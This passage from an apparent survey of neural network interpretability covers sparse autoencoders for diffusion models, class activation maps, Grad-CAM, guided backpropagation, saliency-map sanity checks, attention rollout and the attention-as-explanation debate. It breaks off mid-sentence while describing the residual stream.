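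The units can be useful even if they are not fully explained. In about ten minutes, people found 20 units associated with visible flaws by looking at the images that activated each unit most. Ablating these units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters preferred the repaired images 72.4% of the time. The distances come from images chosen because they strongly activated the units associated with flaws, so the improvement over all the generator's output would be smaller.

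The matching method came from earlier work on image classifiers, and it relies on feature maps, which these generators have because they are convolutional. The main advantage of a generator is in the second stage, where ablating its tree units visibly removes trees from the picture. Ablating a unit in a classifier changes some scores, which then need interpreting.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

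A diffusion model builds a picture gradually. During training, the program mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises, and the network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, asks the network for its prediction ε̂, and uses it to estimate the clean image:

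x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Early estimates are poor, so the program refines them. In one common procedure, it mixes x̂₀ with a slightly smaller share of the predicted noise, runs the network on the result, and repeats this about 50 times.

The network uses the same weights at every denoising step, but its activations change from step to step. The middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has an attention layer with 8 × 8 positions and 1,280 numbers at each. That is 81,920 activations at one step and about 4.1 million over 50 steps. A unit in a classifier has one activation for a given photograph and position, whereas a unit in this layer has 50, one per step, and need not represent the same thing at each step.

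Text prompts add another choice. At each step the program usually runs the network both with the prompt c and with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(empty) + w · [ε̂(c) − ε̂(empty)]

A typical value of w is 7.5. An investigator has to say which layer, which step and which of the two runs an activation came from.

### When layout and detail are settled

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers, in which each position in the image draws on the words of the prompt with weights that add up to 1. Collecting the weights for the word "dog" across all positions gives a heatmap of where the network uses that word. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, credit Tang and colleagues with showing that these layers can provide such maps in Stable Diffusion. They also note that earlier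 studies, including one by Hertz and colleagues on editing images through cross-attention, found that an image's coarse structure appears in the first denoising steps. Particular cross-attention blocks may be responsible for elements such as style and objects, according to findings cited in *TIDE* (2025).

A cross-attention map can only locate words that are in the prompt. If the image contains a window that the prompt doesn't mention, the window has no map of its own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not have this restriction because they learn their features from the activations.

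Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on activations from the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts, used other networks to outline the objects, and gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's area with an IoU above 0.5. They then used the labelled features to predict where each object named in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the final image.

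Features from the first step predicted the rough layout of the scene with an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the clean image at that step, x̂₀, showed no recognisable trace of the scene. For two regions of equal size, this IoU means that they overlap by about 41% of each. By the middle of the process, the predictions had almost stopped improving.

These results are correlations, so the researchers also changed the activations. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position.

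| Stage of generation | Attempt to move an object | Attempt to change the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object appears in the chosen quarter | The composition changes, but the style does not appear |
| Middle | The object stays where it was, with some distortion | The style changes and the composition stays |
| Final | Only small local details change | Only fine texture changes |

In one middle-stage attempt to move a book, a teacup in the target area turned into a book and the original book stayed in place. This suggests that by then a feature can still affect what appears at a position but can no longer rearrange the scene.

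Tinaz and colleagues suspect that interventions in the early stage had to be strong because of the network's wiring. Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them, with skip connections that carry information directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Some of the original signal can therefore bypass a change made in the middle. It can also bypass the change through the run with the empty prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) instead applies the SAE to the network that encodes the prompt, on the grounds that even small changes to the U-Net can have unexpected effects over dozens of steps. This approach is simpler but reveals less about how the image takes shape.

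The layout experiments covered only three objects (a bee, a book and a dog). Tinaz and colleagues expect similar features in other diffusion models, including those built from transformers, because they think the denoising objective matters more than the architecture. If they are right, knowing a model's training objective would help an investigator predict its features. But they ran all their experiments on the same U-Net, so they could not separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

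### Following a feature through time

Training a separate SAE for each stage makes it hard to follow one feature from step to step, because the dictionaries are unrelated. One could instead concatenate the activations from all the steps and train a single SAE on the result, but activations at neighbouring steps are very similar, so the dictionary mostly describes content that the network is only carrying forward.

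Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the predictable part first. They sample six time points from the 50 steps and fit a linear prediction of each activation from the one before. They then keep the initial activation and, for every later time point, only what the prediction missed:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Waᵢ₋₁ + b)

Suppose a number records whether the image contains a necklace, and its values at the six points are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. If the best prediction for each point is the previous value, the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which mark only the point where the necklace appears. The SAE learns from these residuals, and the researchers can convert each feature back into a full trajectory over time.

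In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of the features had at least three-fifths of their effect at a single transition between time points, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. To test whether this timing was real, the researchers changed the prompt partway through generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then used the five features that changed most to infer when the prompt had changed, and were right in 60% of 1,160 cases. Guessing would be right in 25% of cases. The SAE trained on raw activations also scored 25%, because it placed nearly every change at the first transition.

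The residual method had better timing, but it reproduced 47% of the variance in the raw activations, against 58% for the SAE trained on them directly. An investigator who wants to know what is present at a given step may therefore prefer the raw version. When the researchers used all the features, a set of separate SAEs, one for each time point, also dated the change more accurately than the residual method (63% against 45%). This is partly because each feature in the set belongs to one time point, so the time point can be identified from which features are active.

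The method also worked on a diffusion transformer, where the researchers switched the requested object class at one of three points. With five features, it correctly identified the switch point 62% of the time, compared with 54% for a *TIDE*-style SAE, which uses one dictionary for all steps and gives its encoder the current step as input. Part of this result came from the size of the change, since earlier switches alter more of the image. When the researchers removed that cue, the two methods did equally well with five features, but the residual method still did better with all features.

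Yeung and colleagues looked at one layer in each model and are cautious about interpreting the features. Five features were enough to tell when a change happened, but not what kind of change it was. The meaning of most features and their causal role remain unknown.

### Language models that fill in many words at once

Diffusion models for text usually replace noise with masking. In training, the program hides a random share t of the tokens, and the network learns to restore them. The loss is

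E[(1/t) Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | xₜ)]

where xₜ is the partly hidden text and the sum runs over the hidden positions. To write a text, the model starts with every position in the answer hidden and predicts all of them at once. The program keeps some of the predictions, hides the rest again, and repeats the process until the text is complete.

If a diffusion language model is a transformer, it differs in structure from an ordinary language model mainly because each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. But experiments that measure an effect on the next token need a new measure. Activation patching on an ordinary model can use the score for "Rome" as the next word, whereas a diffusion language model has a score for "Rome" at every masked position and every step, and each score depends on which other words have already been filled in. An investigator therefore has to choose a position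 and a partly completed text before comparing two runs.

SAEs need similar adjustments. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They used the same training text and dictionary size for all four models and placed SAEs at six depths in each. For the diffusion models, they trained one set of SAEs on activations at hidden positions and another on activations at visible positions, a choice that does not arise for models that read only complete text.

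One of their tests replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how the model's loss changes:

ΔL = L(with the SAE) − L(original)

Inserting an SAE into an ordinary language model usually raises the loss, because the reconstruction leaves something out. In Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, inserting very sparse SAEs in early layers lowered the loss, an effect that was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models.

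A perfect SAE reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. If the loss falls, the altered model is computing something different from the original, even if the result is better. A low ΔL in these layers therefore does not prove that the SAE is faithful to the model. The loss may fall because the early activations of a partly hidden text contain variation that interferes with prediction, and a very sparse reconstruction filters it out.

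The features seem about as varied as those of ordinary language models. The researchers had a language model write a description of each feature and tested whether the description predicted where the feature would activate. A feature for mentions of the Internet of Things scored 93%, while one that supposedly responded to the letter "e" scored 29%.

Adding a feature's direction to the activations can also steer the text towards a topic. On a combined score for topic and fluency, features from the deepest layer tested in Dream-7B reached 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, although Qwen did better in one of the middle layers. The direction was added at each of 30 denoising steps in the diffusion models, but during a single left-to-right pass in the ordinary models, so the difference may come as much from the procedure as from the features.

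Unlike ordinary language models, models that generate text by denoising can fill in the words in different orders. On 800 school mathematics problems, Dream-7B answered 8% correctly when it filled positions in random order, and 56% and 59% under two orders that began with the positions where it was most confident. In those two orders, the features at hidden positions changed a lot early on and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing even after a word was fixed. In the random order, the features changed less throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help design better orders, but a comparison of three orders is weak evidence that the patterns are linked to accuracy.

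SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version itself. The exception was the deepest layer, where instruction tuning seems to have changed the activations most.

### Are generative models easier to interpret?

None of these studies compares how well people understand a generator and a classifier of the same size and architecture. Chang Ortega and colleagues come closest with their work on joint energy-based models. The attribution maps in that work agreed best with human judgement when the models were trained on a mixture of the generative and classification objectives, rather than on the generative objective alone.

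Deng's claim is most convincing for the variables that the probabilistic form defines. A coordinate of 4 in a variational autoencoder's code is four standard deviations from the mean, so the code is unusual whatever the coordinate represents. In a diffusion model, xₜ is an image with a known amount of noise, and x̂₀ is an estimate of the finished picture that anyone can view after each step. A standard classifier has no comparable variables between its input and its scores.

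The interesting information is often not in these variables. Stable Diffusion's hidden activations contained a rough layout at a step when x̂₀ still showed nothing, and researchers needed an SAE, the same tool they use on other networks, to find it. In the adversarial generator, people could agree on a description for only about 39% of the units in a layer rich in objects. Locatello and colleagues proved that even the code's coordinates need not correspond to anything a person would name, although the code is the variable with the clearest probabilistic definition.

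Deng's view probably suits the models he had in mind better than later ones. Deng and Jaitly (2016), in *Deep Discriminative and Generative Models for Speech Pattern Recognition*, call both kinds of model deep because both have layers of latent or hidden variables. If the designers of a speech model tie one of those layers to tongue movements, an investigator knows what the layer should represent and can check whether it does. If a deep generator is trained only to reproduce its data, she has to work out from scratch what the hidden layers represent, as she would with a classifier. The generator does have the practical advantage that if she thinks a group of units produces doors, she can switch them on and see whether a door appears.

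## Convolutional networks: heatmaps from spatial feature maps

An image classifier outputs only scores. But if it is convolutional, its hidden layers have the same spatial layout as the input image, which investigators can use to find where in the image the evidence for a label came from.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. The results form a feature map, in which each activation comes from the pixels around one position in the image. A pooling layer then shrinks the map, for example by replacing every 2-by-2 block with its largest value. The smaller map records positions less precisely but keeps them in the same arrangement.

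VGG-16 pools four times before its last convolutional layers, which reduces a photograph 224 pixels wide to feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Heatmap programs enlarge such a map to the size of the photograph, as if each cell represented a square of 16 by 16 pixels. But every convolution widens the area that a cell depends on, and by the last convolutional layer that area is 196 pixels wide, which is most of the photograph. A bright cell marks the middle of the region that activated it but gives little information about the region's edges. Fully connected layers lose even this approximate location, because each of their units adds up activations from every position.

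Most of the methods that use this link date from 2013 to 2018, when convolutional networks were the standard choice for images. Barez and colleagues place the visualisation of convolutional filters early in the field's history, starting with Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 pictures of AlexNet's filters. Some newer systems, such as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion, still have convolutional layers, but Tinaz and colleagues studied that network in 2025 with sparse autoencoders rather than heatmaps.

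### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, avoided the problem of fully connected layers by removing them. They ended their networks with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, followed by one layer of weights that turns the averages into scores. Write Aₖ(i,j) for the activation of feature map k at position (i,j), Z for the number of positions, and wₖ for the weight that connects map k to the label "car". The score for "car" is

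S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

M is the class activation map (CAM). It has one number for each position, and the average of those numbers is exactly the score.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two 2 by 2 feature maps: A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], which responds to a wheel at the top left, and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which responds to fur at the bottom right. Their weights for "car" are 1 and −1. The maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score for "car" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The class activation map is A₁ − A₂ = [[4, 0], [0, −2]], which also averages 0.5 and shows that the wheel raised the score while the fur lowered it.

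Zhou and colleagues rebuilt AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet in this way and retrained them on 1.3 million labelled photographs. To locate an object, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. With some tuning of the boxes, the rebuilt GoogLeNet failed to give both the right label and a good box within five guesses for 37.1% of test photographs. AlexNet's error was 34.2%, but it was trained on boxes that people had drawn, while the rebuilt GoogLeNet was trained without any. The original GoogLeNet reached 26.7% when trained with boxes, so the comparison with AlexNet makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

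When the researchers pooled each feature map by taking its maximum instead of its average, the network classified about as well but located objects less accurately. Their explanation is that one distinctive part of an object is enough to produce a high maximum, while a high average requires a response to all of the object's parts.

The method's main drawback is that it explains a rebuilt network instead of the original. Removing the fully connected layers raised VGG's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the accuracy AlexNet lost.

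### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made rebuilding unnecessary by using gradients in place of the output weights. The importance of feature map k is the average effect on the score of a small increase in one of its cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i,j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))

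In a network that ends in global average pooling, raising one cell of map k by 1 raises the map's average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z. This holds at every position, so αₖ = wₖ/Z and

L(i,j) = max(0, M(i,j)) / Z

Grad-CAM and CAM therefore agree in this case, apart from the factor 1/Z and the removal of negative values. In the example, Z is 4, so the importance weights are 0.25 and −0.25. The weighted sum is [[1, 0], [0, −0.5]], and replacing the negative value with zero gives the Grad-CAM map [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The factor 1/Z doesn't affect the picture, because programs rescale heatmaps before displaying them. But without the negative value, the map no longer shows that the fur counted against "car".

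Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they often belong to other objects in the photograph. Keeping them raised the error in locating objects from about 60% to 75%. To see the evidence against a label, an investigator can reverse the sign of the gradients. In the example, this gives [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], which marks the fur.

Gradients have an advantage because they can be computed through almost anything that follows the convolutional layers. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to VGG-16 with its fully connected layers in place, to an image captioning system, and to a system that answers questions about images. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM did on the rebuilt version, without the loss of accuracy caused by rebuilding.

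However, these networks lose the exact link to the score. A fully connected layer can give the same feature a weight of 1 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right. The two gradients then cancel in the average, so αₖ is zero and the feature vanishes from the heatmap even if it decided the label. The maps are also coarse. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier layers were worse at locating objects. These layers respond to local patterns rather than whole objects.

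Grad-CAM has helped to find a real fault in a model. The same researchers trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The model classified only 82% of a more balanced test set correctly, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining with more female doctors and male nurses, but the same number of pictures, raised accuracy to 90%. This improvement supports the explanation suggested by the heatmaps, that the model had relied on gender.

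### Guided backpropagation and deconvolution

Other methods carry a signal all the way back to the pixels and produce much sharper pictures. The plain gradient does this, but it is noisy. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change how the signal passes through rectified units, which set negative sums to zero. The plain gradient passes only through units that were active for this photograph. Deconvolution passes only positive signals, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals, and only through active units. The table shows four units as examples.

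| Unit's sum before rectification | Signal arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), guided backpropagation discards negative signals because they mark features that lower the activation being explained. Its images show crisp outlines of fur, eyes and whiskers. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied these images by Grad-CAM maps to get Guided Grad-CAM, which combines fine detail with Grad-CAM's ability to separate objects. When people were asked which of two objects in a photograph was being explained, they were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone, which is no better than chance.

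Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain that last result in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They argue that guided backpropagation and deconvolution mostly reconstruct the input. In their tests on VGG-16, the visualizations barely changed when they selected a different label.

The argument starts with a network whose filters are random, so that it has learned nothing. Take a patch of the image with two pixels, y = (3, 0), and four filters: (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Only the first two give a positive sum on this patch, so only they are active. Their average is (1, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. The average of all four is (0, 0). With many random filters w, whose weights are normally distributed with standard deviation c, the same thing happens:

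E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for active filters and 0 for the others. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, and because it has removed the negative signals, it never subtracts one. So the patch reappears. With the plain gradient, the signals from above are as often negative as positive, the active filters cancel out, and the picture is noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this simple network because it includes inactive filters, but max-pooling changes that. It sends the signal back only to the position with the largest activation, which is usually an active one, and deconvolution then behaves much like guided backpropagation.

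Small filters matter because the cancellation needs many filters for each pixel they cover. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and about a thousand filters are enough for a close reconstruction. A unit in a fully connected layer has a weight for every pixel and colour in the image, or 150,528 for a photograph of the usual size. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters returned a recognisable cat, which shows that the architecture alone can produce a convincing picture. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units returned noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, a fully connected network could not match a convolutional network with 64 filters. Leon Sixt found an error in the proof of the reconstruction result, but these experiments support its conclusion.

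Training has some effect, because a trained network's filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, and these are missing from the picture. But when Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random, the picture was almost the same as for the fully trained network. The picture therefore shows which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers, but almost nothing about how the network then computes a label.

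They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient changed a great deal but the guided picture hardly changed, which they count against the guided picture. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Grad-CAM and called the method robust. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner, and the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still marked the right animals. The two experiments differ slightly, because the Grad-CAM maps explained the original labels and not the network's new answer. Still, the network gave "tiger cat" a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, so a Grad-CAM map that lies on a cat shows where the evidence for "cat" is, but not that the network predicts a cat.

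### Randomising the network

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests.

In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't learn how digits or clothes relate to their correct labels, so its heatmaps ought to differ from those of a properly trained one. They used Inception v3, a large convolutional classifier of photographs, and small convolutional and fully connected networks for digits and clothing.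 They compared the heatmaps by rank correlation and measures of visual similarity.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. When they shuffled the labels, the guided maps changed visibly but still covered most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have accepted them as explanations.

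With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input (or its difference from a reference image), so the input's shape stays visible whatever the gradients are. On images of digits with a black background, for example, every background pixel has the value 0 and gets a score of 0 from any network.

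Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output looks much like a guided picture. They also show how edges can arise from convolution itself. In a network that sums the rectified outputs of a single 3-by-3 filter, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights belonging to whichever of the nine nearby outputs are active. In a patch of even brightness, the nine are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the heatmap, even though the filter is random.

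### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could have produced the failures. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network will respond to it too. A good method would then produce similar heatmaps for both networks.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both objects in a random network but only the espresso in the trained one. The evidence is mostly a set of example maps, but it shows that the method can respond to training. This is compatible with the findings of Nie and colleagues. Training on the combined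 photographs may have made the convolutional layers filter out baboons, and a method that shows what gets through those layers would then mark only the espresso. Guided backpropagation could still give nearly the same map for every label within one network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the randomisation itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. When the top layers are random and the bottom ones still trained, anything the bottom layers filter out cannot affect the output. In their example photographs, areas such as grass and the surface of a lake were irrelevant both before and after randomisation. A faithful heatmap should leave such areas blank both times, so the two maps will resemble each other. In residual networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections add to the effect by carrying activations around each block. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34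 left its scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the original scores.

The tests also reward noise. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, compares corresponding patches of two heatmaps and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would do very well. This may be part of the reason the noisy plain gradient did.

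Binder and colleagues then covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and checked how well each method predicted the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, though it had done worse than both in the randomisation tests. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2016. Guided Grad-CAM, which later failed the randomisation tests, agreed with occlusion slightly better than Grad-CAM did, but both agreed only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.25.

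Neither group of critics disputes that a heatmap is useless for finding out what a network learned if it stays the same when every weight is replaced. Their objections undermine the use of the tests to rank methods, since a map can change for bad reasons or stay similar for good ones.

Researchers continue to use the tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, repeats the negative finding about guided backpropagation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies layer-by-layer randomisation to an image transformer and takes the low similarity between its maps as a sign that they show what the model uses. This result is reassuring, but maps of pure noise would also have low similarity.

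### Visualising a classifier with a generator

Feature visualisation has its own version of the problem. It arises when an investigator searches a generator's codes instead of pixels, a method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016:

z* = arg max f(G(z))

Here G is the generator, z is its input code and f is the activation of the chosen unit in the classifier. This method uses a generative model to interpret a discriminative one.

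It is hard to know how much of the pictures' realism comes from each network. *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (Karagounis, 2024) relied on an encoder and a comparison network trained on real images, and on a generator trained against a discriminator. If the picture for a "car" unit shows a car on tarmac, the unit may respond to tarmac, or the generator may be unable to draw a car without it. An investigator could repeat the search with a generator trained on other photographs and trust only what appears both times. She could also apply the randomisation test by running the search on an untrained classifier. If that produced an equally convincing car, the car's realism would come from the generator.

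Karagounis trains the generator without any photographs. The generator receives a label and produces an image, the frozen classifier labels that image, and training adjusts the generator until the two labels match. Anything in the images must therefore come from the classifier or the generator's architecture. The generated images work as adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Adding them to photographs changed VGG-16's predicted label about 30% of the time when no pixel changed by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255, and almost 94.5% of the time when the limit was 35 levels.

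This is a short preprint with one set of measurements, but it suggests that some of what activates a classifier's units means little to people. Karagounis proposes measuring the quality of a visualisation by the rate of changed answers. That rate measures how strongly the classifier responds to a picture, so a pattern nobody can make sense of could score as well as a clear drawing of a car.

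## Transformers: attention patterns, the residual stream and experts

The filters of a convolutional network connect fixed neighbourhoods, so a researcher knows in advance which pixels can reach which cell. In a transformer, the connections between positions depend on the input. The network keeps one vector for each token from the first layer to the last, and every layer adds to those vectors. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers process each position on its own with a small fully connected network or, in many recent language models, with a few small networks that a router picks from a larger set.

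Attention patterns, residual stream vectors and router choices are easy to record, which makes them convenient to interpret, but this doesn't show that the network's computation divides along these lines.

### What an attention pattern records

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at position i by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that position i gives to position j is

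Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the queries and keys. The head then combines the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and a further matrix turns the result into the update for position i. The matrix A is the attention pattern. Each of its rows adds up to 1, and in a decoder-only model the entries for later positions are zero.

An attention pattern shows the weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a full stop whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to the word "not", whose value vector has length 5. The full stop then contributes a vector of length 0.09, and "not" contributes one of length 0.5. A heatmap would highlight the full stop, although most of the head's output comes from "not".

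### Attention rollout

Above the first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents only the word at that position. Take a network with two layers, one head in each, that reads the review "not good" as two tokens. Suppose each token can draw on the other and the patterns are

A₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.6, 0.4]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.2, 0.8]]

The first row of each matrix is for "not" and the second is for "good". In the last layer, the position of "good" puts only 0.2 of its attention weight on "not". But it had already put 0.6 on "not" in the first layer, which a picture of the last layer doesn't show.

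Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to combine the layers. Each position also keeps its old vector, so rollout averages every pattern with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results:

Âₗ = (Aₗ + I)/2 and R = Â₂Â₁

Here Â₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.3, 0.7]] and Â₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.1, 0.9]], which gives R = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.36, 0.64]]. The share of "not" in the final vector for "good" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, and three quarters of it (the 0.9 × 0.3 term) was added in the first layer.

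Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients and with the effect of removing words better than raw attention did. However, its numbers depend on strong assumptions. Rollout averages the heads, ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and assumes that attention supplies half of each new vector. If attention supplied only a tenth, the share of "not" in the example would be 8% instead of 36%. Rollout also does not use the output scores, so it gives the same map for "positive" as for "negative". It gives a rough estimate of how information could have mixed, which is not enough to explain why the model chose a label.

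### The dispute over attention as explanation

Barez and colleagues describe a wave of attention visualisations after the transformer appeared, followed by criticism and debate. Jain and Wallace started the best-known exchange with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied networks for classifying texts and answering questions. In most of these, a recurrent network read the text and a single attention layer weighted its hidden states.

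In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. The rankings agreed only weakly when the network was recurrent. They then shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the prediction. Finally, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probabilities only slightly, and they often found some. They argued that if two very different sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be called the reason for it.

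For example, suppose a recurrent network processes "not good" and passes information between the two words, so that both hidden states contain the same number, −2, for sentiment. Any attention weights that add up to 1 then give −2. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same answer as 0.1 and 0.9, because the hidden states no longer represent the words separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights for one text at a time, whereas a real network computes its weights with parameters that have to work for every text. They therefore trained a complete adversarial model to match the original predictions with different attention:

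L = TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) − λ · KL(α′ ‖ α)

The first term measures how far the adversary's predictions ŷ′ are from the original ones, and the second rewards attention weights α′ that differ from the original α. The adversary could move its attention away from the original, but datasets varied in how far it could do so before its predictions got worse.

They also passed the weights to a simpler classifier that looks at each word without its context. This classifier did better with the original model's weights than with the adversary's or with equal weights, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On some of the datasets, a network whose attention was fixed at equal weights did about as well as the normal one. The task doesn't require learned attention there, so researchers can't use those datasets to settle whether attention explains anything.

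Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights are often compatible with the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can still be informative. Neither side disproved the other's experiments, and the remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be unique. An auditor who must state why a system rejected an application probably needs a unique explanation, but a researcher looking for a place to start doesn't.

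Most of the evidence came from recurrent networks with one attention layer. Transformers have many layers and heads, so the numbers do not apply to them, but the underlying problem remains because after the first attention layer every vector in a transformer can also contain information from several words.

Attention patterns have proved more useful as one part of a tested mechanism. Induction heads, which Barez and colleagues use as a recurring case study, continue repeated sequences. If "Ada Brandt" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again, the head attends to "Brandt" and raises its score as the next word. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before. The key at "Brandt" therefore stands for "comes after Ada", and the query from the second "Ada" matches it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads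 in small models, which made the models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text.

The attention pattern located the behaviour, but explaining it also required the keys, the output and the intervention. The whole head is a better unit of analysis than its attention pattern, although in this case even the head can be understood only together with the earlier head.

### Decoding the residual stream

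The two heads communicate through the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds two updates:

rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Δattention + Δfeed-forward

After the last layer L, the network normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the scores for the next token. Because the layers only add, the final vector is the vector at any earlier layer plus all the later updates:

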